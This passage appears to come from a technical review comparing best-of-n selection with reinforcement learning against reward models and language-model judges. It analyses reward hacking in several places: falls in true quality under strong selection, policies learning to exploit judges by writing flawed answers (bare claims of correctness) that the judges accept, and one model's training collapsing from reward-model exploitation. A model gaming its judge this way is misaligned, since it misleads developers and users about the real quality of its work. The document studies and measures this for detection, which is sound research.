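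| Steady improvement | rises | rises |
| Rise, then fall ("reward hacking") | rises | falls |
| Fall, then rise ("reward grokking") | falls | rises |
| Steady decline | falls | falls |

Khalaf and colleagues' theorem places two conditions on the selection method. Stronger selection must steadily shift probability towards higher-scoring responses, and the proportional change in a response's probability must increase with its score. Best-of-n selection meets both conditions, so as selection gets stronger, true quality can change direction at most once, provided it is bounded.

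That conclusion is too broad, because the curve can rise again after it falls. Suppose one note in a million is perfect and the judge scores it above even the flawed notes. The curve would rise, fall as flawed notes were selected more often, and rise again once n reached the millions. The result by Gui and colleagues allows for this, because it only limits the selection curve to no more turns than Q. A single peak is therefore guaranteed if quality turns at most once along the judge's ranking, from rising to falling.

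The table also needs careful reading at the low end, because n can't be less than 1. If quality improves as the score rises only among the very lowest-scoring responses and declines over the rest, the theoretical peak lies below n = 1, and a real test shows only a decline. Yano and colleagues give a more useful condition for right-or-wrong answers. Going from one response to two helps if right answers outscore wrong ones more than half the time.

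### When the curve levels off

A judge can also stop helping without doing harm. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how the possible gain depends on M, the number of comparisons used to train a reward model, and K, the KL divergence allowed. They found that it grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

Selecting harder increases the gain while K is smaller than log M, but beyond that point the training data limit it. In the mathematical model, a comparison gives no information about responses outside the pair, so M comparisons can at best identify the best of 2M responses. If quality is normally distributed, the expected quality of that best response grows only as the square root of log M. Real reward models do generalise to new responses, so the formula needed testing.

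Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained judges with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Each judge then chose among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts. For the smallest judge, a curve based on √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in the highest gain. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, and one based on √M explained 80.3%. √log M also fit the larger judges' results better than log M did. On either logarithmic curve, the highest gain grows slowly with more comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%.

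These results explain why quality reaches a limit, but not why it then falls. Aouad and colleagues recorded the highest point of each selection curve, tuning n separately for each judge, so their fit doesn't describe what happens beyond that point. If a judge can't tell its top responses apart, its curve goes flat, as it does for judges that only accept or reject. Quality falls only if the highest-scoring responses are worse than those just below them.

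A developer can't use the formula to decide when to stop adding comparisons either. At n = 8,192, K is about 8 nats, so the formula, taken literally, implies that comparisons beyond the first 3,000 or so add nothing. In the experiments, however, the peak kept rising up to 300,000 comparisons.

### How often quality falls in practice

Some recent falls in true quality are large. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) used a trained reward model to choose among up to 512 responses from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. On GSM8K, the accuracy of the chosen responses peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. On a set of hard reasoning problems outside mathematics, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. In one GSM8K example, the top-scoring answer out of 1,000 was long and methodical but wrong. It calculated half of the wrong person's laundry at one step and ignored the required answer format.

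*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports falls in true quality in simulated robot control. Every few steps, the policy proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements. The judge was a physics simulator that predicted each sequence's result and scored its safety and progress. Khattar and colleagues deliberately built errors into this simulator, for example by making its simulated arm respond too strongly to commands.

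On one group of tasks near simulated human hands, the robot completed 82% of attempts safely at n = 30 but 70% at n = 75. On a task that involved handing over a soda, completion fell from 50% at n = 5 to 10% at n = 75. Khattar and colleagues chose these cases because they showed the effect, and the samples are small, with 50 attempts per point in the first case and ten in the second. Over all 60 tasks, the safe completion rate with the faulty judges rose from 43.8% at n = 1 to 47.0% at n = 75. With an accurate simulator, it reached 49.8%.

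A check on saved decisions gives firmer evidence of the cause. Khattar and colleagues took the same sets of candidates and picked from each the best-scoring movement that the judge predicted to be safe. The number of picks that were actually unsafe rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75 candidates. A stricter safety rule wouldn't have caught these, because the judge had predicted no violation.

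Many published curves show no fall in true quality. Gui and colleagues tested four trained reward models on GSM8K and MATH-500, with up to 256 answers to each problem. When the reward model saw both the question and the answer, none of the eight curves had a statistically clear fall. When they hid the question, the accuracy of one model's picks on MATH-500 peaked at n = 4 and was six points lower by n = 256. In the pools of 32 responses that Frick and colleagues published, falls were rare and occurred only in code generation.

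If true quality doesn't fall as n grows, the judge may have no serious flaw at the top of its ranking, or n may have been too small to reveal one. With 32 responses per prompt, a flaw that affects one response in a thousand appears for only about 3% of prompts.

Most of the falls in true quality described here involve trained reward models, whose scores can separate any two responses. Prompted judges with coarse scores may be less vulnerable to rare flaws. If a judge gives a perfect ten to 5% of responses, including the 0.1% that are flawed, random tie-breaking will pick a flawed response at most about 2% of the time, however large n becomes. The ties also limit how much selection can improve quality.

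### Softer and more cautious selection

Soft best-of-n selection can reduce the damage by not always taking the top score. It picks each response with a probability proportional to e^(λ × score). At λ = 0 every response is equally likely, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n selection. With the four notes scored 7, 9, 6 and 8, and λ = 1, the friendly note that leaves out the day has a 64% chance of being picked instead of 100%. The good note, which scored 8, has a 24% chance.

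Khalaf and colleagues tested this on 60,000 responses to a single prompt. They made the proxy score equal to true quality except in the top 5% of responses, where higher scores meant lower quality. From about n = 50, soft selection with the best λ picked responses about 10% better than ordinary selection did. In the robot experiments at n = 75, the best of four settings raised safe completion by four to five points when the simulated arm responded too strongly or too weakly, but by only about one point when the judge got object positions wrong.

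The right λ depends on the judge, and finding it requires a sample of responses labeled for quality. The same sample can be used to find the best n from the selection curve. Yano and colleagues propose a rule for stopping early that needs no labels. It models a prompt's scores as two overlapping normal distributions and assumes that the one with the higher mean belongs to the correct answers. When the judge's quality is unknown, a test should check that assumption too.

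Whether selection needs softening may depend on how one measures success. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) shows that more sophisticated methods can beat best-of-n selection on average quality, but that best-of-n is close to optimal on win rate, the share of comparisons its picks win. The two measures can differ because a very bad response can lower the average a lot but counts as only one lost comparison.

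Yu and colleagues still picked the response with the top score, but they changed how it was scored. They trained a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of typical responses. The network makes larger errors on unusual responses, and they subtracted this error from the reward model's score as a penalty. With the penalty, accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at n = 512, so most of the fall disappeared. The long, wrong answer about the laundry dropped from first place to 996th. That answer also lacked the required ending, so the penalty may work partly as a check on format.

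The penalty helped less on the hard reasoning problems, where accuracy still fell from 18.5% to 11.0%. Choosing by the penalty alone gave 22.1% at n = 512, so the reward model's score was making the picks worse.

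## What training does that selection does not

Best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning can give different results even when they start from the same policy and use the same judge. They differ in how they treat the size of scores, tied scores, and responses that the starting policy rarely writes.

### The size of the scores

Selection depends only on the order of the scores, so stretching the gaps between them doesn't change the picks. PPO and GRPO also use the size of those gaps, so the same change can alter what the policy learns.

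A second judge might rank the four notes about the water in the same order as the first but give the friendly one 90 instead of 9.

| Note | First judge's score | Adjusted by GRPO | Second judge's score | Adjusted by GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First note | 7 | −0.45 | 7 | −0.58 |
| Friendly note, no day | 9 | 1.34 | 90 | 1.73 |
| Third note | 6 | −1.34 | 6 | −0.61 |
| Useful note | 8 | 0.45 | 8 | −0.55 |

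Best-of-4 selection returns the friendly note with either judge. But training on the first judge's scores makes the useful note more likely, while training on the second judge's makes it less likely.

Adding ten to every score, or doubling every score, has no effect on GRPO because the algorithm subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. In PPO with a KL penalty, doubling the scores halves the penalty's weight relative to the judge's scores.

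### A perfect ranking can teach slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies two properties of a reward model. Accuracy is the share of response pairs that the model ranks correctly. Reward variance is the variance of its scores across the responses that the policy would write to one prompt. This variance equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independent responses, so it depends on the size of the gaps between scores, which accuracy ignores.

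No reward model can beat a perfectly accurate one at best-of-n selection. A perfectly accurate model ranks every set of candidates by true quality, so it always picks the best candidate, however small the gaps between its scores.

Small gaps between scores can slow learning in training. Suppose a policy writes a good note half the time and a bad one half the time, and has one adjustable number for each note. The gradient for the good note's number is the note's probability times its score minus the average score. With scores of 1 and 0, that is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. With scores of 0.51 and 0.50, it is 0.5 × (0.51 − 0.505) = 0.0025. Both pairs of scores rank the notes the same way, but learning starts a hundred times more slowly with the second pair.

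Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this for ordinary language models, which write one token at a time. If V is the reward variance at the start of training, averaged over the training prompts, then the time needed to raise average quality by a given amount is at least proportional to

V^(−1/3)

If every gap shrinks by a factor of 1,000, V falls by a factor of 1,000,000 and this minimum time rises by a factor of 100. The theorem assumes training moves in tiny steps and follows the exact gradient, while real training estimates the gradient from samples. The constant of proportionality depends on the length of the responses and on how strongly the network's outputs react to changes in its weights.

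Another of their theorems shows that, for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that takes arbitrarily long to improve it and an almost completely inaccurate one that improves it quickly. The slow model ranks all responses correctly but gives them nearly equal scores. The fast one gives a high score to a single excellent response and low scores to all the others, which it ranks in the wrong order. Its speed depends on how often the policy already writes the excellent response.

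This theorem needs stronger assumptions. The KL penalty must be small, and the policy must be tabular, meaning that it has a separate adjustable number for each complete response to each prompt. Unlike a language model, such a policy can't apply what it learns on one prompt to another. The theorem shows that a reward model's accuracy alone doesn't determine the speed of training. Its full version allows for both fast and slow training at almost any level of accuracy, so it doesn't imply that accurate reward models tend to make training slow.

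Razin and colleagues used a policy with 2.8 billion parameters and treated an existing reward model's scores as true quality. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from an existing dataset. They made a sixth by dividing the true scores by 1,000 on half of the training prompts, which kept its accuracy at 100%. They then put all the reward models on the same overall scale.

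| Reward model | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses only | 66.0% | 0.630 |
| Trained on the existing dataset only | 58.7% | 0.314 |
| True scores, shrunk on half the prompts | 100% | 0.111 |
| True scores | 100% | 0.256 |

True quality rose much more slowly in training with the shrunken scores than with less accurate reward models. For the first couple of epochs, training with one of the imperfect reward models even raised true quality more than training with the true scores. That advantage disappeared in longer training, where true quality levelled off sooner with an imperfect reward model and sometimes fell.

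Reward variance correlated more strongly with the gain in proxy score than with the gain in true quality. In this experiment, its correlation with the gain in true quality after one epoch was 0.83. In four variations with a 1-billion-parameter policy, that correlation was only 0.26 to 0.41, compared with 0.66 to 0.94 for the gain in proxy score. Each correlation comes from a handful of reward models.

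The shrunken reward model is also an unusual case. Its scores were nearly constant on half of the prompts, so the policy learned from little more than the other half. The training algorithm, RLOO, compares each response's score with the scores of other responses to the same prompt, but doesn't divide by their standard deviation. GRPO does, and *Rate or Fate?* (2026) points out that this division amplifies the signal when the scores in a group are close together. In a group of two, GRPO turns scores of 8.001 and 8 into +1 and −1, the same values it gives scores of 9 and 1. GRPO would therefore undo most of the shrinking. Razin and colleagues used GRPO with four public reward models, but not with the shrunken one.

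The division also makes GRPO give a gap of 0.001 as much influence as a large, real difference on another prompt, even if the small gap is only noise.

Among the public reward models, the best one depended on the policy. The reward model with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score for every policy, but it was the least accurate on the policies' responses, and its gains in true quality were among the smallest. A good training judge therefore needs to rank responses reasonably well and give them clearly different scores. A selection test measures only the ranking, although the tester could calculate the variance for each prompt from the same scores.

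### Groups with no differences

Selection breaks ties at random, but GRPO learns nothing from a group whose responses all have the same score. Its formula would divide zero by zero, and *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes that standard implementations set the result to zero. The computation used to generate and judge those responses is wasted.

A tie for first place weakens selection, but GRPO loses its whole signal only when the entire group ties. If the judge gives the four notes 8, 8, 8 and 7, selection picks one of the first three at random. GRPO gives those three an adjusted score of 0.58 and the fourth −1.73, so the policy learns to avoid the fourth note. Landesberg found a tie for first place on 99% of prompts, but some of those groups may still have been useful in training.

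With a judge that only accepts or rejects, the size of the GRPO update depends on the share of the group that it accepts. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) gives the sum of the adjusted scores, ignoring their signs, as

2G√(p(1 − p))

where G is the number of responses in the group and p is the share accepted. For a group of eight, the sum is 8 when the judge accepts four responses, 5.3 when it accepts one, and zero when it accepts all or none.

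As the policy learns to satisfy the judge, unanimous groups become more common. If the judge accepts half of the policy's responses to a prompt, fewer than 1% of groups of eight are unanimous. That share rises to 43% at an acceptance rate of 90%, and to 92% at 99%. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training with GRPO, recommends recording the share of unanimous groups from the first step, because training can stop making progress while the other measurements still look healthy. A selection test on the starting policy can't predict this problem, because the groups it samples may all be mixed.

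Ties can also remove a judge's influence when its score is only one part of the reward. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) considers a reward that combines a prompted judge's score for the reasoning with whether the resulting program runs correctly. If the judge gives every response in the group the same score, the combined reward ranks the responses by program success alone.

A stronger judge doesn't necessarily produce fewer ties. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), two prompted judges, Flash-Lite and the stronger Flash, assessed descriptions of situations in a multi-step task. Flash was 1.4 percentage points more accurate than Flash-Lite when they ranked a group of descriptions, but 1.8 points less accurate when they scored each description separately. Flash gave mostly very high or very low scores, so half of the pairs tied. When it ranked the same descriptions, only 2.7% of pairs tied.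 Trained judges can also produce ties. The 32-billion-parameter reward model in *IRPM* (2026), which writes out its scores, gave equal scores to 8.2% of pairs, and averaging eight sampled scores removed many of the ties.

### Pairwise verdicts in the training of Beam

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a practical example. Beam is an open-weight language model with 501 billion parameters. For open-ended conversation, Reflection trained it using GRPO and a generative reward model, its term for a language model that judges responses in writing. The judge compared each of the policy's responses with a fixed response from another model, called the anchor, and rated it on a five-level scale from strongly worse to strongly better. Reflection converted these levels to rewards between 0 and 1.

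For any one prompt, the policy's response was always in the same position, either first or second. A judge that favours the first position would therefore shift every reward in the group by a similar amount, and GRPO removes that shift when it subtracts the group's mean reward.

Reflection also tried having the judge score each response on its own. The scores within each group covered only about a quarter of the reward range, and pairwise verdicts worked better. The report doesn't give the size of the difference or explain why the narrow range mattered when GRPO's division by the standard deviation would have widened it again. One likely reason is that Reflection subtracted a penalty for long answers from the reward. If the judge's scores span 0.25 instead of 1, the same penalty is four times as large relative to them. Scores in a narrower range may also have tied more often.

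A finer scale didn't solve the problem. Reflection tried rewards based on the numbers used to calculate the judge's preference probabilities, but these gave nearly the maximum reward for tiny or non-existent improvements. So a judge can score responses too close together, or too far apart when there is no real difference between them.

The choice of anchor affected the rewards too. When the anchor was too easy to beat, the rewards were close to the maximum from the start. Anchors from mid-sized models worked at first, but by the end of training the policy beat them so consistently that the rewards bunched near the maximum. For factual questions, Reflection scored 16 responses to each question in advance and discarded the questions on which all 16 received the same reward.

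Reflection also used the spread of rewards to forecast the gains from training. In its formula, the average reward rises in proportion to the standard deviation within groups until it reaches the best reward found among k samples. Over 318 training runs, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains, compared with 0.46 for the best of k samples alone, which is the most that perfect selection could achieve. These gains are in the reward, not in true quality.

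### How rare responses become common

Best-of-n selection can multiply the probability of a response by at most n. If one note in 10,000 has a flaw that the judge rewards heavily, selection with n = 16 will pick a note with that flaw at most 16 times in 10,000. Training has no such limit, because each round starts from the policy that the previous round produced. If every round doubled the odds of the flawed note, 45% of the notes would have the flaw after 13 rounds, and 99% after 20.

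The policy has to write a flawed response before the judge can reward it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine these two conditions in a quantity they call exposure:

exposure = responses per step × how often the policy writes the pattern × how often the judge accepts it

A pattern here is a kind of response that does no real work on the problem but some judges accept as correct, such as a bare claim that the answer is right. Suppose each training step samples 256 responses. A pattern that makes up 3% of them and that the judge accepts 60% of the time is rewarded about 4.6 times per step. One that makes up 1% and that the judge accepts 90% of the time is rewarded about 2.3 times. The policy should therefore learn the first pattern sooner, even though the second is the worse flaw in the judge.

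Lyu and colleagues used GRPO to train the policy, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The seven judges were language models, some general-purpose and others fine-tuned for checking answers. Each judge compared the policy's answer with a reference answer and accepted or rejected it. A rule-based checker, which did not affect the rewards, recorded whether each answer was actually correct.

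The original policy wrote the patterns too rarely for any to spread. Lyu and colleagues therefore seeded 14 patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with about a quarter replaced by flawed ones. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of these examples, and the researchers rotated the shares across three versions of the policy. Because the policy's habits changed between versions while a given judge's errors did not, the experiment could separate the effects of the two.

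Before training, the researchers measured how often each judge accepted each pattern on 471 problems, and how often each version of the policy produced it. They counted a pattern as exploited when the share of accepted wrong answers with that pattern had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

This happened in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first exploited pattern had the highest exposure, which is the product of acceptance rate and frequency. It had the highest acceptance rate in only 6 of those runs and was the policy's most frequent pattern in only 2. In 5 runs it was neither the most accepted nor the most frequent.

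High accuracy on normal answers did not keep the policy from exploiting a judge. One judge scored 97.9% on the policy's normal answers, averaging its accuracy on correct and incorrect ones, and the policy exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model that judge was fine-tuned from scored 93.3%, and the policy exploited it in one run of three. The more accurate judge was much more likely to accept some of the flawed patterns, which rarely appeared in the normal answers.

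Lyu and colleagues then made predictions for ten more runs before training began. In four, a rule rejected one pattern, to simulate a developer patching the judge. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in three of these. In the other six runs, they seeded only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples, and chose pairs for which exposure gave a different prediction from either the acceptance rate or the frequency. Exposure was right in all six, and gave a correct range for when exploitation would begin.

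Every case of exploitation occurred on hard problems, and GRPO's group adjustment explains this well. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of the responses on hard problems and nearly two thirds on easy ones. An accepted response to a hard problem therefore stood out more from its group, and a flawed answer that was accepted received an adjusted score about 2.6 times as large as it would have on an easy problem.

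Exposure predicts which pattern spreads first, but another pattern can replace it later. In four runs, the first pattern to spread had a lower acceptance rate than the other seeded pattern, and in three of those runs the other pattern had taken over by step 300. Once the first pattern fills most of a group, the group's average reward is close to that pattern's acceptance rate, so only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can then spread. The judge's worst flaw may therefore matter eventually, if the policy still occasionally produces the pattern that exploits it.

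Reflection's forecasts of Beam's behaviour use a similar product. How fast a behaviour spreads depends on g × π(1 − π), where π is the share of responses that show it and g is how much better those responses score than the others, in standard deviations. For the same g, a behaviour that starts in 10% of responses spreads about nine times as fast as one that starts in 1%. Reflection used such forecasts to change the rewards before unwanted habits, such as unnecessary formatting, became common in training.

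The evidence for exposure is strong within a narrow setting. It comes from one small policy, 300 training steps and known patterns. The 33 seeded main runs began from only three fine-tuned policies. Seeding made exploitation possible at this scale, but it doesn't reproduce how a flaw arises naturally. A larger policy might find flaws that nobody had thought to measure.

### What a clean selection test can miss

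The figures for the untouched policy show how large the blind spot is. Before any seeding, only 19 of its 174,760 responses matched one of the 14 patterns, or about one in 9,200. The chance that a pool of 16 responses contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 19/174,760)^16 ≈ 0.0017

or about 0.2%. A test with 500 prompts and 8,000 responses has a 42% chance of containing none at all. If there is one, and the judge ranks it first, the average quality of the picks at n = 16 changes by at most one part in 500. The confidence interval of such a test is usually several percentage points wide, so the curve will look clean.

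Training samples many more responses than selection does. Each training run by Lyu and colleagues sampled 76,800 responses, which would include about eight flawed ones at the natural rate. Reflection generated more than 100 million responses while training Beam. The same rate would give about 11,000 flawed ones, although the rate would differ for a different policy and different tasks.

The rate of reward also matters. In the main runs, a pattern was rewarded between 234 and 804 times before exploitation began. At the natural rate, exposure is at most 0.03 rewards per step, even if the judge accepts every flawed response, so 300 rewards would take roughly 10,000 steps. This extrapolates far beyond the experiment, and the policy might well stop producing the pattern between rewards. Still, it suggests that a clean selection test is better evidence about a short training run than about a long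 one.

Someone who reads the responses in the pool can find more frequent flaws. In the main runs, the exploited pattern with the lowest exposure was rewarded 1.92 times per step, or in 0.75% of the responses. At that rate, a test with 8,000 responses would contain about 60 accepted answers with the pattern. They could still be hard to see in the selection curve. If the judge accepts a fifth of all responses and the system picks among those at random, these answers would make up only about 4% of the picks.

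Measuring exposure directly avoids part of the problem. Instead of waiting for the policy to produce each known flaw, the tester writes examples of it, shows them to the judge on a few hundred prompts, and counts how often the judge accepts them. The tester then counts how often the policy produces each flaw. Lyu and colleagues used 4,000 samples per set of problems for this count. If a flaw never appears in 8,000 samples, its true rate is probably below one in 2,700. This check is inexpensive, but it covers only the flaws on the tester's list.

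Repeating the selection test on later checkpoints (saved copies of the policy from during training) requires no list. Once a pattern has grown to 1% of responses, about 15% of pools of 16 contain it. Each repetition needs new responses and new grades. The test finds a flaw only after the policy has started to learn it, so the checkpoints have to be close enough together for the test to find the flaw before it becomes common in the responses.

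Reflection similarly collected new human ratings every two weeks, using the latest checkpoints' responses to 200 to 300 prompts. Readers cared most about how fully a response covered the request in early checkpoints, but staying on point mattered more to them as Beam improved. A judge that agreed with readers at the start could therefore come to disagree with them, even if no one had found a flaw in it. Reflection also reports that the first version of its recipe peaked early on its internal evaluation and then collapsed as the policy exploited the reward model.

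### Training on the judge's picks

Some training methods are closer to selection. The simplest is to sample n responses to each prompt, keep the one the judge picks, and fine-tune the policy to imitate the picks. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) describes the purpose as getting the benefit of best-of-n selection while generating one response instead of n each time someone uses the model.

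The gap between selection and training should be smaller when the policy is trained to imitate the selected responses. The size of the scores does not affect which responses it imitates, and a tied group still supplies one, chosen at random. If imitation were perfect, one round with n = 16 could make a flaw at most 16 times as common, and the selection curve at n = 16 would show the trained policy's average quality. In practice, imitation is imperfect, and the policy may copy superficial features of the selected responses more easily than whatever makes them good.

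*BOND* (2024) trains a policy to match the distribution of best-of-n picks and shows that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has this same distribution as its optimum when the reward is the logarithm of a response's position in the ranking. Selection multiplies a response's probability by n × u^(n−1), where u is again the fraction of the starting policy's responses that score lower. At its optimum, reinforcement learning multiplies the probability by a factor proportional to e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the KL penalty. With r = log u and β = 1/(n − 1), e^(r/β) equals u^(n−1), so the two methods give the same distribution.

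This reward depends only on the order of the judge's scores, not their size. *BOND* conjectures that this makes it harder to exploit. That seems plausible for flaws that depend on extreme scores, but a bad response that the judge ranks first still gets the highest reward.

Preference pairs built from the judge's picks also discard the size of the scores. Pukdee and colleagues analysed reward models trained on pairs in which the preferred response is the best of n and the other is an independent random response. With unlimited data and no ties, such a reward model learns the original ranking, and its scores depend only on a response's position in that ranking. Developers usually take the rejected response from the same n candidates instead, which gives nearly the same result when n is large. DPO likewise uses only the order within each pair, and when the pairs are fixed in advance, the policy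 can't introduce new kinds of responses for the judge to reward. Frick and colleagues trained nine policies with DPO, which therefore tested their reward models less severely than PPO or GRPO would have.

Repeating the procedure makes rare flaws dangerous again. *Faster WIND* (2024) describes iterative methods that update the policy supplying the candidates as training goes on. If the policy imitates the selected outputs perfectly and the judge's ranking stays the same, two rounds of best-of-16 are equivalent to one round of best-of-256, and three rounds to one of best-of-4,096. If the judge always ranks a flawed note first and the starting policy writes one in 10,000, the flaw appears in 0.16% of notes after one round, 2.5% after two, 34% after three and more than 99% after four.

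## How well selection results have predicted training results

A claim that a test predicts a judge's "downstream performance" can mean that results on a benchmark of labelled responses predict the gain from best-of-n selection, that they predict the quality of a policy trained on the judge's scores, or that the gain from best-of-n selection predicts the quality of the trained policy. A developer who hopes to replace a training run with a selection test needs evidence for the third claim, but researchers seldom report any.

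Benchmark accuracy can correlate with both the best-of-n gain and the quality of the trained policy even if the gain doesn't predict that quality. For example, if benchmark accuracy across many judges had a correlation of 0.87 with the best-of-n gain and 0.5 with the quality of the trained policy, the correlation between the gain and the policy's quality could be anything from about zero to 0.86.

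Most of the evidence comes from five studies. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, used the same ten reward models for best-of-n selection and for PPO. Frick and colleagues compared many measures of nine reward models with human votes on the policies trained with those models. Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models they had also tested in selection. Zhang and colleagues used prompted judges both to select answers and to supply rewards. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained policies against language models they had fine-tuned as judges, but did not test selection.

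| Study | Judges used in training | Training method | Accuracy against selection | Accuracy against training | Selection against training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10 reward models | PPO | Yes | Yes | One measure |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 reward models | DPO | No | Yes | Yes |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 reward models | PPO | Yes, for 113 | Yes | Scores listed side by side |
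| Zhang and colleagues | 3 prompted models | GRPO | No | Yes | No |
| Liu and colleagues | 14 fine-tuned language models | GRPO | No | Yes | No |

### Benchmark accuracy and the best-of-n gain

Benchmarks predict selection results well. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between a model's average score on RewardBench 2 and its average result in best-of-16 selection on seven sets of tasks. Accuracy on the benchmark's factual questions was the best single predictor. Accuracy on its mathematics problems predicted selection results well in mathematics and code.

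The figure was probably so high partly because the reward models varied widely in quality, and a mixture of good and terrible judges is easier to rank than a group of similar ones. The fairly weak policy probably helped too. Malik and colleagues used Tulu 3 8B SFT, an early training stage of an open model, because stronger policies got too many of the 16 responses right. With those policies, a reward model's selection results on one task were a poor predictor of its results on another.

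Wen and colleagues found a similar relationship in a more artificial setting. They made ten versions of a preference dataset, each with a different share of its labels reversed, and trained a reward model on each. Each reward model served as the gold model once, with the other nine as judges, which gave 90 combinations. For each combination, they divided the gain in true quality from optimizing against the judge by the gain from optimizing against the gold model. In best-of-n selection, this ratio is the same as recovery.

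A judge's accuracy on the responses in the original RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with its recovery. Judges with similar accuracy could still behave very differently under heavier selection. As n grew, true quality hardly fell with one gold model but fell noticeably for nearly every judge with another.

### Benchmark accuracy and the trained policy

Accuracy predicts training results less reliably. Malik and colleagues used PPO to train Tulu 3 8B SFT against 17 reward models, and averaged each trained policy's scores on nine sets of tasks. Before PPO, the model scored 54.1. The table groups the reward models by how well they matched the policy and the training prompts.

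| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu family, matching prompts | 9 | 50–69 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu family, deliberately bad training data | 3 | 6–42 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69–73 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Tulu family, different prompts | 2 | 66–67 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

The nine good, matching reward models differed by almost 20 points on the benchmark, but the policies trained with them scored within 1.2 points of one another. Once a reward model was decent, a higher benchmark score brought no visible benefit. There may still be differences that these results don't show, because Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each configuration, so a policy that reached 60 and then collapsed would look the same as one that stayed at that score.

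The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores, but the best of them raised the policy's score only from 54.1 to 54.5. The mismatch with the policy was not extreme, since Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model and differ only in their later training. Malik and colleagues did not try reward models with a different tokenizer, which would have been harder to combine with the policy, so the experiment covers only closely related models.

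The cause of the drop is unclear. Malik and colleagues found that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from the model they were built on, so training may have moved the policy towards text typical of another model. Alternatively, the Llama-based reward models may have spread their scores differently, which would change the strength of the KL penalty relative to the reward. The gap remained when Malik and colleagues reran these models with the penalty reduced from 0.05 to 0.0325, which counts against the second explanation, although the reduction was small.

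Other benchmarks would have been misleading in the same way, because the Llama-based reward models also ranked at or near the top on the original RewardBench, RM-Bench and the benchmark by Frick and colleagues.

Wen and colleagues found that accuracy on RewardBench's responses had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-n selection and 0.61 with the results of PPO. They attribute the gap to selection being more local and stable than PPO. Their other results suggest that the choice of test responses also mattered, because the gap disappeared when they measured accuracy on the policy's own responses (0.64 for selection and 0.65 for PPO).

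PPO results were also harder to predict than selection results within a single subject. A judge's accuracy on mathematics correlated at 0.61 with its selection results on mathematics, but at only 0.15 with the PPO results. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompts influence each other during training. In selection, the judge's choice on one prompt does not affect the next.

The most useful test pairs also differed between selection and PPO. Accuracy predicted selection best when the better response in each pair came from the middle of the gold model's ranking and the worse one from lower down. For PPO, it helped to take the better response from near the top and the worse one from the middle. One possible explanation is that PPO moves the policy towards responses it rarely wrote at first, so the judge has to tell good responses from very good ones. The difference also suggests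 that selection at a large n, which depends on the top of the judge's ranking, might predict training better than selection at a small n, but Wen and colleagues did not test this directly.

### Similar agreement, opposite results

Liu and colleagues found that judges can agree equally well with labels but train very different policies. They treated scores from 0 to 9 given by GPT-OSS-120B, a large open-weight model, as true quality, and fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to predict those scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others, the reasoning judges, wrote an analysis first.

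Liu and colleagues measured agreement on 738 examples with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 100 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. They then used each judge to train policies with GRPO and had GPT-OSS-120B score the results.

| Judge | Agreement | Policy's score from GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rises, then falls |
| 14B, no reasoning, with grading rubrics | 89.7 | Rises, then falls |
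| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Rises, then falls |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Rises, then falls |
| 4B, reasoning, also trained on GPT-OSS-120B's analyses | 85.9 | Keeps rising |
| 8B, reasoning, also trained on GPT-OSS-120B's analyses | 89.3 | Keeps rising |

Policies trained with the highest-agreement judge failed. Two judges with nearly equal agreement, 85.9 and 86.0, led to opposite training results. Every policy's score from the judge used to train it rose close to the maximum.

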